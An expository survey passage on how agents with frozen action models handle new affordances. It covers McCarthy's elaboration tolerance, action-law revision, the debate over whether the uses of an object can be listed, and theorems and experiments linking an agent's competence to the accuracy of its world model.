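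Minimising abnormality doesn't give this result. In the expected history, the gluing succeeds and makes the block abnormal afterwards. In a rival history, something is already wrong with the block at the start, so the gluing fails and the block is normal later. As in the Yale shooting problem, minimisation keeps both histories. Thielscher found that every action was impossible in at least one of the histories that minimisation keeps, which leaves the robot paralysed. Thielscher's remedy is to assume away only uncaused abnormalities. This rules out the rival history, because gluing causes the later abnormality but nothing causes the earlier one.

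Obstacle lists can also be too long. Ginsberg and Smith describe a world of blocks in which a block can't move to a place that another block occupies. Suppose a rod joins blocks A and B, and the robot wants to move A to where B stands. B moves along with A, so the place is empty by the time A arrives, but the rule still forbids the move. An exception for joined blocks would wrongly allow the move when a third block stands where B would have to go. Joining the blocks made a new action possible, but a frozen list of obstacles would rule it out.

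Ginsberg and Smith therefore derive obstacles from general constraints, such as that two objects can't be in the same place. Their program first works out the result of a move as if nothing could prevent it, then checks whether that result violates a constraint. Moving the dumbbell passes this check if B has a free place to go and fails otherwise, without anyone having to write a rule about dumbbells. General causal rules had the same advantage in the suitcase example.

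Someone still has to specify which constraints can block which actions. If there is a potato in the exhaust, the constraint that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust doesn't determine whether turning the key does nothing or blows the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith remark that a potato in the exhaust nozzle surely wouldn't stop a space shuttle from taking off. A description in terms of forces could predict the outcome in either case, but would need much more detail than "turn the key".

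### What a bridge changes

For decades, McCarthy used a puzzle that involves both obstacles and opportunities. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries get eaten. Saul Amarel's 1971 representation describes each state with three digits, which give the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, and a simple program can find a solution with eleven crossings.

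McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, imagines giving the puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle neither mentions nor excludes a bridge. The dunce then suggests a helicopter, a winged horse, and having the others hang onto the outside of the boat while two people row. When told the solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or lack oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

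Circumscription handles both halves of this conversation by having the reasoner assume that there are no relevant objects beyond those that the puzzle and common sense imply, and that nothing is wrong with the boat. In a puzzle, everyone accepts these assumptions as a convention. McCarthy adds that a person who met these six travellers beside a real river should treat them as a hypothesis.

*Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) defines a formalism's elaboration tolerance as how conveniently people can modify it to take account of new phenomena, such as a bridge that someone points out. Amarel's representation has very little of this tolerance. It allows five moves, one for each possible boatload, and every move takes the boat across. The 32 states can describe where everyone stands after some of them have walked over the bridge, but no move gets people across without the boat, so a programmer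 would have to redefine what a move is. In the situation calculus, the programmer can just add sentences about the bridge and leave the rest of the theory unchanged.

For an agent with a frozen action model, the content of those sentences matters more than how easy they are to add. Suppose the model already contains a general law that people on foot can cross a river by any bridge. The agent then only needs to learn that there is a bridge upstream, which is a fact about the state of the world. If the freeze lets it add objects, it can accept this fact, withdraw its assumption that there was no bridge, and make a new plan. If the model has no law about bridges, the agent needs a new action or a new effect, which the freeze forbids even if one sentence is enough to describe it.

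Some of McCarthy's other variations require deeper changes. In one, three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him. The original theory treats being a cannibal as permanent, but this variation makes it a fluent, a property that can change over time. McCarthy warns that a language with separate types for missionaries and cannibals "would freeze the intolerance into the language itself". Even raising the number of missionaries and cannibals from three to four each requires someone to find the old number and replace it, because stating both numbers produces a contradiction. McCarthy calls this replacement "minor brain surgery".

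### Revising the laws of action

Varzinczak studied such surgery systematically. The running example is an agent that buys coffee from a machine, and its theory contains three kinds of law:

coffee → hot

¬coffee → [buy] coffee

token → ⟨buy⟩ ⊤

The first is a static law. It means that anyone holding a coffee is holding a hot drink. The second is an effect law. Its square brackets mean "after every way of doing this", so an agent without a coffee always has one after buying. The third is an executability law. It means that an agent with a token can buy.

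Events can refute any of these. The agent might get a cold coffee. The machine might run out of cups, so the coffee pours away through the shelf. A blackout might stop the agent from buying even though it has a token. The theory might also be missing a law, as when another customer buys a coffee and the machine then goes out of order.

A graph can represent the theory. Each node is a possible state of the world, and each arrow is labeled with an action and leads to a state that the action can produce. The effect law holds if every "buy" arrow from a state without coffee leads to a state with coffee. To give up this law, the agent has to allow for a graph in which at least one of those arrows leads to a state without coffee. To give up the executability law, it has to allow for a state in which it has a token but from which no "buy" arrow starts.

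Giving up a law in this way is contraction. Varzinczak's method measures the distance between graphs and makes the smallest change that removes the unwanted law, so that the agent doesn't lose other laws unnecessarily. Expansion simply adds a law. Revision adds a law that may conflict with the existing ones and gives up whatever stands in its way. After the blackout, the agent would ideally end up with a weaker law:

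token ∧ power → ⟨buy⟩ ⊤

This outcome depends on having a fluent for "power". Without one, contraction can make the agent stop relying on tokens, but the agent's language has no way to express when tokens do work. McCarthy likewise observes that taking in a new phenomenon can require changing the language as well as the sentences in it.

A frozen action model rules out all of these operations, though the agent can still correct a mistaken belief that it has a token. The freeze keeps the agent from gaining abilities, and because it also forbids contraction, the agent can't give up a law that has failed. Unless the law contains a catch-all exception like Ab, the agent will go on expecting a token to be enough in every blackout.

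### The argument that nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver

The dunce's idea of hanging onto the outside of the boat is a new use for an object the puzzle mentioned from the start. Some biologists and complexity scientists hold that no list of such uses can be complete, and that this limits what any algorithm can do.

The argument came from a problem about evolution. Swim bladders evolved from the lungs of lungfish, and nobody could have listed beforehand all the new functions that lungs might take on. *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) concludes that we can't assign probabilities to such changes because we don't know the set of possibilities. McCarthy had said much the same about the bridge. People who hear the puzzle don't start with a set of possibilities that includes bridges and sea monsters, so they have nothing to assign probabilities to. McCarthy inferred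 that agents need assumptions they can withdraw, whereas the 2009 paper inferred that no law of nature is sufficient to determine how the biosphere evolves.

*No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) described the set of things that could serve a given function as "indefinite and unorderable". Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, extended this claim to affordances in general, which they say set theory cannot capture. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, applied the claim to artificial intelligence.

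The argument starts from ordinary objects such as a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, lever the lid off a paint tin, hold a window open or scrape putty off a frame, and has more uses when combined with other things. Unlike whole numbers, these uses don't come in an order where each one leads to the next. Nor does one use imply another. In an example from *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022), we can't deduce from an engine block's use as a paperweight that it can also crack coconuts. Because we can neither generate the uses in order nor deduce them from one another, we can't list them all.

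*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) concludes that no mathematics based on set theory can deduce how the biosphere will evolve. In set theory, two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. The paper points out that we can't list the uses of a screwdriver or of an engine block, so we can't prove that the two sets of uses are identical. *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* (Garte, Marshall and Kauffman, 2025) repeats the claim that set theory fails to capture evolution's creativity.

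Roli and colleagues argue that general intelligence requires an agent to improvise, which means finding and exploiting new affordances. They define an AI agent as an algorithm that turns sensor inputs into actions. They argue that algorithms cannot handle uses at all, because nobody can list uses in advance. They conclude that no system equivalent to a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can have fully general intelligence, even if it controls a robot body. They accept that such systems may still become powerful and quite general.

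The argument starts from the observation that someone can probably add to any list of uses. This is the qualification problem in reverse, and it is plausible, but the steps that follow are much weaker.

The members of a set don't have to be listable. The real numbers form a set, although Cantor proved that no list can contain them all. Two sets are identical if they have the same members, whether or not anyone can prove that they do. For example, mathematicians reason about the sets of outputs of computer programs, even though no general method can determine whether two programs give the same outputs for every input. We can also prove that a screwdriver and an engine block have different sets of uses, because only the screwdriver can turn a small screw.

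Kauffman and Roli's claim is easier to defend if "use" is too vague to define a set, because uses depend on purposes and surroundings that don't exist yet. But a modeler can remove much of that vagueness by fixing the agent, the outcome it intends and the physics of its surroundings. The formal definition by Khetarpal and colleagues does this, and under it every state-action pair either is an affordance or isn't.

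In the engine block example, it is true that using the block to crack coconuts can't be deduced from using it to hold down paper. But both uses can be deduced from the block's weight and hardness, together with some facts about paper and shells. An agent that knows these properties can work out uses it has never seen.

### Generating uses from low-level actions

A program can generate possibilities from a small, fixed set of parts, but the claim about algorithms depends on the assumption that a program can find only the uses someone has listed. Suppose a robot arm has six joints, and each joint can receive one of ten commands at every step. That makes a million combinations per step and 10⁶⁰ sequences of ten steps. Anything the arm could do with a screwdriver in ten steps is one of those sequences, including uses that no person has thought of. Keystrokes and processor instructions can be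 combined in the same way. A keyboard with 100 keys, for example, can produce 10⁴⁰ different texts of 20 characters. In each case a short program can produce the sequences one after another, so nobody has to write the list in advance.

Whether an action counts as new therefore depends on the level of description. "Spear a fish with a screwdriver tied to a stick" may be missing from every list of uses, but doing it requires no new motor commands. The level of description matters in biology too. *Biocosmology* (2022) counts possible biospheres by the arrangements of their smallest parts, beginning with the base pairs of DNA. There are four kinds of base pair, so a stretch of 100 has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. We can count all these sequences without knowing which ones would help to build a swim bladder. *Biocosmology* concludes that deterministic laws for the development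 of biological complexity are at least practically impossible, and reports that some consider them impossible even in principle. Being able to describe every use in terms of low-level actions doesn't refute the practical claim, but the claim of impossibility in principle needs more support than the lack of a list of uses.

A riddle that Roli and colleagues use as evidence for their view shows how the level of description matters. It presents sums that make no simple sense as arithmetic. The solution is to count the closed loops in the digits, so that an 8 contributes two and a 1 contributes none. They take this to show that solving problems requires switching between frames in a way that algorithms can't manage. A program that receives each digit as a number can't detect the loops, but one that receives the digits as images can count them with a routine calculation.

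Experts can miss consequences of even a short, complete list of actions. McCarthy wrote that if the boat in the missionaries and cannibals puzzle held three people, four of each could cross but five of each could not. The rules were fixed and fully known when he wrote this, but Joohyung Lee later showed that five of each can cross.

So an algorithm can find new uses without a list of them. This doesn't ensure that an agent with a frozen action model stays competent, however, because an action model must cover what low-level actions do as well as which ones are available. How much it covers of what they do varies from case to case.

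Processor instructions are the most favourable case. A manual specifies exactly what each instruction does to the computer's memory, so an agent with a frozen copy can work through the steps of any program it writes, which is a composed affordance, and predict the result, as long as the program affects only that computer. A model of keystrokes might correctly predict that pressing each key puts a character on the screen, but not that typing a certain line of text and pressing enter will delete a folder. Similarly, a model of motor commands may perfectly predict how each command turns a joint, but not what happens to a drawer when the arm pushes a bar wedged in its handle.

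Describing actions at a lower level turns unlisted actions into sequences of familiar ones. But the model does not cover the effects of the unlisted actions unless it also describes effects at a lower level, as a physics simulator does.

The set of low-level actions isn't always fixed either. If the robot builds a second arm and connects it to its own controller, it gains commands that aren't in its model. An engineer could still describe these commands as familiar electrical signals, but a model that goes no lower than joint movements contains nothing about what those signals do.

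### Choosing among the possibilities

An agent could in principle generate every sequence, but this would take far too long. A program that tried a billion sequences per second would need 10⁵¹ seconds to try 10⁶⁰ of them, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The agent therefore has to concentrate on the few options that might matter. To crack a coconut, for example, it should consider how hard and heavy an object is and ignore its colour.

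Philosophers know this difficulty as a broader version of the frame problem. Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, describes it as the problem of designing a machine that uses information to competently perform the tasks an intelligent agent can do. Miracchi quotes Daniel Dennett, who described intelligence as partly "a matter of using well what you know". On this view, an agent with a correct and complete action model could still fail because it couldn't tell which parts of the model were relevant to its problem.

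Miracchi doubts that computation alone can solve this. Her target is computationalism, the view held by Jerry Fodor and others that thinking is a kind of computation. A computer responds to the form of its symbols, whereas people respond to what things mean. Miracchi's example is the rule that you bring a gift when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation may be spoken, emailed or posted, in any number of wordings, and the gift may be wine, flowers, a dessert or a toy for the colleague's child. No physical feature is common to all the invitations or all the gifts, just as none is common to all the uses of a screwdriver.

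This is a better argument than the one about lists, because it explains why an open-ended category might be difficult for a machine. But Miracchi doesn't conclude that artificial agents can never cope, and expects the right combination of computation, body and environment to succeed. The example is also somewhat less convincing now that language models, which compute only over symbols, readily recognise a dinner invitation in unfamiliar wording and suggest a suitable present. They learned this from examples, without anyone giving them a list of invitations.

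Roli and colleagues have another reason for doubt. Something is useful only in relation to a goal, and they hold that organisms have goals of their own because they constantly maintain and repair themselves. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) likewise argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, replies that language models also have an internal history, in their weights and in the text they are processing. That reply addresses memory more than self-maintenance. The dispute makes little difference, though, for an agent whose goals come from someone else. Once a person has told the workshop robot to open the drawer, that goal determines whether the steel bar is useful, whether or not the robot has goals of its own.

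An agent can also get better at judging relevance while its action model stays frozen. It can learn which options to examine first without changing any preconditions or effects, and the stored macros of the 1972 STRIPS robot already shortened its search for plans. But this kind of learning can let in knowledge that the freeze was supposed to keep out. Suppose the robot pushes the wedged bar by accident, the drawer opens, and its search procedure learns to try pushing bars whenever a drawer is stuck. The action model still predicts that the drawer will stay shut. If the robot sometimes acts on its learned preferences even when the model predicts failure, it will open the next stuck drawer.

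## Theorems that tie an agent's competence to the accuracy of its model

A robot that has learned to push wedged bars behaves as if it knew about levers, even while its frozen action model predicts that the drawer will stay shut. An agent's choices can therefore reflect knowledge that isn't in its stored model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns only the choices. It shows that if an agent reliably reaches a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. So an agent whose choices reflect a badly wrong model can't reliably reach that wide a range of goals.

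### Goals that work like bets

Each goal in the theorem is made up of steps, which require the agent to take a certain action or bring about a certain state, either now, at the next moment or eventually. A goal can be a single sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence, so "open the drawer, take the wrench, shut the drawer" has depth 3. The theorem assumes that the agent reaches every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate.

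The proof uses either-or goals to find out what such an agent expects. Suppose that pushing a bar opens a drawer with probability P, and that a robot has to push the bar ten times, resetting everything after each push. Before it starts, it must press one of two buttons. The left button commits it to the drawer opening at most k times, and the right button to more than k times. The robot reaches its goal if the number of openings matches its commitment. Since the pushing is the same either way, only the choice of button affects its chance of success.

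If P is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings in ten is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. An optimal agent therefore presses the right button when k is 0, 1 or 2, and the left button when k is 3 or more. An observer who sees the agent change buttons at k = 3 can estimate P as 3/10 without looking inside the agent.

A higher failure rate makes the switch a less precise guide to P. An agent with δ = 0.4 may already press the left button at k = 2, because its chance of winning with that button, 0.38, is more than 60 percent of its chance with the right button, 0.62. The observer would then estimate P as 0.2. More tries make the estimate finer but the goal deeper. Each try adds two steps, the push and its outcome, and the button adds one more, so N tries give a goal of depth 2N + 1.

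Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ obeys this bound for every state, action and next state:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 49 × 0.96 = 47.04. The square root of their quotient is about 0.10, so the estimate lies between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. The bound shrinks as goals get deeper or the agent gets more reliable. Even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information about its environment if its failure rate stays below 1 for very deep goals.

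The same formula also limits how competent an agent can be when the estimate from its choices is inaccurate. Suppose P is 0.5. For an agent that fails at most 10 percent of the time, relative to the best possible agent, on every goal up to depth 9, the estimate can be off by at most 0.26. If it is off by 0.3 or more, the agent must exceed that failure rate on at least one of those goals.

### What one false prediction costs

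An estimate inferred from an agent's choices need not match any model stored inside the agent, but the two are close if the agent plans strictly by its stored model. Richens and colleagues point out that their procedure recovers an agent's own model if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. If those choices are also nearly optimal in reality, the estimate must be close to both the stored model and the truth, so the stored model can't be far from the truth.

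The wedged bar is an extreme case. Pushing it always opens the drawer, so P is 1, but the frozen model gives 0. A bet on a single push exposes the error. The robot presses the button for "the drawer stays shut" and always loses a bet that an optimal agent would always win, so its failure rate on this goal of depth 3 is 1. The formula gives the same result, because P(1 − P) is zero when an outcome is certain, and the formula then allows no error in the model at any failure rate below 1.

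One such failure sets δ to 1 for the whole set of goals, however well the robot does everything else. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that this problem affects every suboptimal agent that decides using only the present state and goal. For any failure rate below 1, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which such an agent's failure rate is higher.

Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that broke their assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each length. Every group failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents.

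The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. With bets of up to 50 tries, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000. Raising the limit to 600 tries reduced these errors only to 0.155 and 0.031, presumably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned.

These agents planned with explicit models, so the test shows that the procedure can extract a model from an agent that has one, but it is weaker evidence that other kinds of competent agents contain models. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) tests model-free agents, which learn how good each action is for each goal (its Q-value) without learning to predict the next state. Its method recovered the environment's dynamics from the Q-values alone, and the results suggest that agents that perform better encode more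 accurate dynamics. The method has not been tried on very large environments.

Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the theorem for average failure in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The average error of the recovered model is at most the sum of a term that shrinks as the number of tries grows, a term proportional to the average failure rate, and a small remainder. One missing effect therefore lowers a frozen agent's average success rate only slightly, as long as few of its goals depend on that effect. If 1 percent of the robot's jobs need a lever, not knowing what levers do makes it fail at most that 1 percent. But if the robot keeps adding levers to the workshop, the share of jobs that need them may grow, and its average competence would then fall even though its model is no less accurate about anything else.

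### Agents that need no model

Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal even if we can't infer the size of any transition probability from its choices. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best. If pulling opens a drawer with probability 0.9 and prying with probability 0.6, it should pull, and the same is true if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. Over many steps, the sizes begin to matter because the agent has to compare long courses of action.

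Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), an older and much-quoted result, seems to contradict this. They claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows that an agent which makes its environment as predictable as possible must, under several strong assumptions, have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby then counted that policy as the model. But a policy that takes the same action in every state, like that of a thermostat stuck on, also qualifies, and nobody could use it to predict anything.

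Competence at a single long-term goal doesn't require much knowledge either. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much information an optimal policy for one reward contains about its environment. That amount is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions. A full table of transition probabilities for that environment has 1,900 independent entries. An agent with one fixed goal can therefore be optimal without knowing most of the table, and it has to know the rest only if it must pursue a wide range of goals.

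### Which assumptions a new affordance breaks

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the whole state, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. These assumptions are standard, but an agent that builds things can violate each of them.

Unlocked affordances usually cause no problem. When the robot opens a drawer and reaches a wrench, it moves between two states that were in the environment from the start, and it can shut the drawer again.

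Composed affordances are also harmless, since they consist of actions that the environment already contains. Storing a procedure as a single new action enlarges the set of actions, but Richens and colleagues prove in a lemma that adding an action never lowers the best achievable chance of reaching a goal, because an agent can always ignore the new action.

The same lemma explains how a frozen agent falls behind when its model lacks new actions, such as the commands for a second arm. Suppose the best possible agent could reach some goal with probability 0.6, and the robot reaches it with probability 0.54, so δ is 0.1. If the second arm raises the best possible probability to 0.9 and the robot carries on as before, δ rises to 0.4.

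Reachability fails whenever the robot does something it can't undo, such as sawing a bar in half or gluing down a lid. The proof requires the agent to be able to return to earlier states because it measures a probability by having the agent repeat an action many times. If the agent can take an action only once, the proof can use only bets on a single attempt, which show whether success is more likely than failure but not by how much.

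An unmodelled affordance raises a different problem, because whether the theorem's assumptions hold depends on how fully the state is described. If the description includes whether the bar is wedged, pushing has the same outcome probabilities whenever the same state recurs, and the assumptions hold. If the description omits this, a push that did nothing yesterday opens the drawer today in what looks like the same state. Then either the agent no longer sees the whole state or the probabilities have changed, so an assumption fails. If the robot can keep making new objects without limit, no finite list of states is enough. The theorem is therefore least informative about the affordances that a frozen model handles worst.

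*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of these restrictions by extending the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. The guarantee is weaker. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and goals of depth up to 50, the maximum error is about 0.19 instead of 0.10.

As Cifuentes explains, the goals in the extension to hidden states still refer to the true state, so an agent can reach one without being able to tell that it has. But if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it doesn't need to know the underlying world to be optimal. In the extreme case where every state looks the same to the agent, it doesn't have to learn anything about the hidden world.

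### Frozen weights and changing predictions

Hidden facts matter to an agent when they affect what it will observe later, and Nayebi's theorem on memory covers this case. Suppose the robot's camera shows the same picture in two situations, but in one of them the robot has just wedged the bar into the handle. Pushing the bar opens the drawer at least 90 percent of the time in that situation and at most 10 percent in the other. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the two, it must bet the same way in both, and it will usually be wrong in one. By Nayebi's formula, its average failure rate on this pair of bets is at least 0.44. To do better, the robot has to remember what it did with the bar.

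Nayebi extends this to environments that switch between regimes, where the same action calls for opposite predictions in different regimes. An agent can then keep its average failure low only if it has a memory that tracks the current regime. Fitting a lever to a drawer amounts to such a switch because it changes the right prediction about pushing the bar.

None of this requires the agent's parameters to change. The theorem of Richens and colleagues defines an agent as a function that takes the whole history so far and a goal, and returns an action. A fixed function can return different actions for different histories. A language model with frozen weights is such a function. Reading the note about the wedged bar can change its bets on the drawer, in which case running the extraction procedure before and after would recover two different models from the same weights.

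So the theorem limits the competence of agents whose choices can't reflect what they have found out, such as a planner with an action model that experience can't change. It doesn't imply that frozen weights limit competence, since a frozen network that reads its own notes avoids the limit to the extent that it can learn from text. Experiments are needed to show how well actual networks do this.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) analyses agents that choose among options by predicting how each will turn out. The prediction is computed from what the agent was given, so it adds no evidence. More simulated runs, more reasoning or more parameters can bring the agent closer to the best decision its information supports, but the agent needs new information to do better than that. The robot will not discover levers by planning longer with its frozen model, but a single accidental push would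 supply the missing fact if the robot had somewhere to store it.

### When the environment changes

An agent may face changes in its environment as well as new goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that keeps performing well across a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model, meaning one that represents which variables influence which. The result holds regardless of how the agent was trained or built.

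Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. The extra knowledge is about how variables that change at the same moment affect each other. Suppose pressing a pedal raises a latch and opens a lid in a single step. The transition function shows that both happen, but not whether the latch releases the lid or the lid lifts the latch. An agent that only has to open the lid can press the pedal without knowing which. If someone then disconnects the pedal and ties a cord to the latch, the agent needs to know, because pulling the cord opens the lid only if the latch controls it.

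The same issue arose in the ramification problem, where Lin's causal rule for the suitcase still applied to new ways of raising the latches, but a list of effects for each action did not. Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests that causal knowledge has this advantage outside logical theories too. An agent that remakes its surroundings causes many of the changes it must adapt to, so it needs causal knowledge from the start or some way of acquiring it as it builds.

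Recovering such knowledge from behaviour is harder in practice than in the theorem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the extraction procedure for causal models assumes unlimited queries that return the policy's exact action probabilities. It says that the number of experiments an observer would need if each returned only a sampled action is an open problem. The observer also has to know the agent's goals, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of a goal and a model. For example, a robot that never touches the bar may have no model of levers, or it may not have the goal of opening the drawer.

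### How much error an agent can afford

The theorems so far show how accurate an agent's model must be if the agent is competent. The simulation lemma, a standard tool in reinforcement learning, conversely shows how much competence a given accuracy guarantees. Suppose that for every state and action, the predicted and true distributions of next states are at most ε apart, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as in the definition of affordances. Then for any plan of H steps, the model's estimate of the plan's chance of success is off by at most H × ε, because the prediction and reality have a chance of at most ε of diverging at each of the H steps.

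An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted chance of success may overrate that plan and underrate the best one. Each error is at most H × ε, so the agent's chance of success is at most 2 × H × ε below the best possible. With H = 50 steps and ε = 0.001, the gap is at most 0.10. A frozen model with small errors everywhere is therefore good enough for fairly long plans, though the guarantee weakens as plans get longer.

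When a frozen agent overrates a plan, it carries out the plan and sees it fail, but it never tries a plan it underrates, so it sees nothing wrong. The missing lever is an error of the second kind. The robot could correctly predict the outcome of every plan it chooses and still never use a plan that would open the drawer. Comparing its predictions with what happens would then reveal no mistakes. To find the error, someone has to compare the robot with an agent that can do more.

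Most agents also don't need a model that is accurate everywhere. Two models are value-equivalent if they assign the same value to each plan in a chosen set, under a chosen measure of value, even if they predict different outcomes. Suppose a bar that the robot drops rolls to the left or right wall with equal chance, but the model always predicts the left wall. The model's error for this action is 0.5, which is far too large for the simulation lemma to give a useful guarantee. If the robot's goals don't depend on where the bar ends up, the error doesn't affect how well the robot achieves them.

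Value equivalence holds only for the chosen plans and measure, and building something can change which details matter. Suppose the robot installs a machine by the right wall, where a rolling bar would jam it. The direction of the roll now affects many of the robot's plans, so the model's existing error about that direction is no longer harmless. Designers who leave irrelevant details out of a model before freezing it are assuming that the agent will never make those details relevant.

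This is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. That theorem requires accuracy everywhere because its goals include a bet on every possible outcome of every action, including where the bar rolls. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

### Models that are accurate in places

Lu and colleagues studied agents that are competent at some things but not others. Their method tests whether an agent does well on bets about a single transition, such as opening a particular door with a key. If it does, its choices must encode an accurate probability for that transition, even if it is wrong about others. The error bound is also tighter than the general one from Richens and colleagues. In a key-and-door example with goals of depth 100, the maximum error was 0.67 percent, compared with 5.31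 percent under the general bound.

They tested this in a maze with 625 positions. In one task, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and the agent consistently found nearly optimal routes. In another, they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, and the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The agent had the same knowledge of the maze in both tasks, so its competence depended on which transitions the task required.

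The check is hard to apply to an agent that builds things, because it needs the true probability of each transition or a good estimate from a simulator or past records, and a newly invented device may have no simulator or records. Lu and colleagues proved that the agent's behaviour doesn't determine its model for transitions that don't pass the check, because one can construct a false model under which the agent's poor choices look reasonable. An observer who sees the robot fail with a new device therefore can't tell from the failure alone whether it predicted badly or planned badly.

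Khetarpal and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2026 by starting from affordances. Their agents use ready-made skills, such as picking up a block, and each skill has an intended result. The agent must do well on most tasks of a given depth, where "well" means that its chance of success is at most ζ below the best possible, and "most" means that it misses this mark on a random task with probability at most δ. Their theorem implies that such an agent's choices encode an accurate model of the actions it can use successfully. For example, with bets of 100 tries, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the chance that a probability recovered from those choices is off by more than 0.1 is below 1 percent. The theorem does not cover actions the agent cannot use successfully.

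The theorem compares the agent under test with the best possible agent that has the same set of affordances, so whether a frozen agent counts as competent depends largely on what that set includes. If it includes only what the robot could do when its model was frozen, the robot can build any number of levers it never uses and still keep a perfect record, because its old skills still work and its model of them is still accurate. If the set grows with everything the robot builds, the robot's record gets worse. The theorem supports the view that a frozen agent can stay competent at a fixed list of jobs, provided what it builds doesn't interfere with them.

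Limiting an agent to a short list of options also makes planning much faster. Khetarpal and colleagues examined this effect in theory and in block-stacking trials. Suppose a task needs one particular sequence of five actions, and the agent guesses sequences at random until one works. With 100 possible actions, it needs ten billion guesses on average. If a partial model narrows the choice to 10 actions that include the right ones, it needs 100,000. But if even one of the five actions is missing from the list, the agent will never succeed.

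The remedy is to let the agent occasionally pick an action from outside the list, and to adjust how often it does so. In the same example, the formula gives an average of at most about 3.5 million guesses when the list is complete, and at most about 390 million when one of the five actions is missing. That is slow, but still much faster than choosing among all 100 actions every time.

This remedy works when the agent has left a useful action off its list, but not when it considers the action and predicts the wrong result. A robot that tests its guesses in simulation with its frozen model will reject the lever every time. It has to try the lever on the real drawer to find out that it works.

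## Experiments with planners and learned world models when new actions become possible

Since about 2020, researchers have built planners that start exploring when a plan fails, and have measured what these agents could do before and after exploring. Other researchers have tested whether neural networks that predict the next state track which actions are possible. Nearly all of these experiments use small simulated worlds, so the experimenters know exactly what the agent's model leaves out.

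### A planner that lacks one operator

In *SPOTTER*, Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2020) built three puzzles, each with two rooms separated by a locked door. In the first, the agent has to pick up a key and open the door. In the second, a ball lies directly in front of the door, so the agent has to move the ball before it can use the key. The third has the ball in the same place, but the agent has to reach a square in the far corner of the next room.

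The planner has operators for going to an object, picking it up, putting it down and using a key. These operators refer to objects, not grid squares, so the planner can't specify where to put the ball. The operator for putting an object down also doesn't specify whether the object will then block something else. The agent can plan to pick up the ball, but it must put the ball down to free its hand for the key, and it can't prove that the door will then be clear. The planner therefore finds no plan for the second puzzle, though it solves the first from almost every starting position.

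Unlike STRIPS, this planner makes no prediction about the door, which avoids a false belief but leaves the agent stuck.

When the planner finds no plan, SPOTTER moves the agent with low-level actions such as stepping forward and turning, at first at random. After each step, the planner checks whether it can reach the goal from there. Eventually the agent happens to move the ball that blocks the door, and the planner finds a plan to go to the key, pick it up, go to the door and use the key. The program then works backward through this plan to find the facts the plan depends on, such as that nothing blocks the door and the agent's hand is free. These facts become the effects of a new operator. A reinforcement learner trains to produce them, and the program searches for preconditions under which it does so reliably. The program then adds the new operator to the planner's list.

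Sarathy and colleagues ran the sequence ten times, giving SPOTTER 10,000 attempts at the first puzzle, 20,000 at the second and 10,000 at the third. SPOTTER learned the operator for moving the ball in the second puzzle and used it immediately in the third, with no further learning and no drop in reward. They also tested three reinforcement learners that had no planner, two of which had the same hand-written routines as SPOTTER for actions such as picking up objects. These learners needed about 800,000 to 1,000,000 attempts to settle on a solution. With that much practice, they did better than SPOTTER on any single puzzle, because SPOTTER divides a task into subgoals, which can lead to a longer route.

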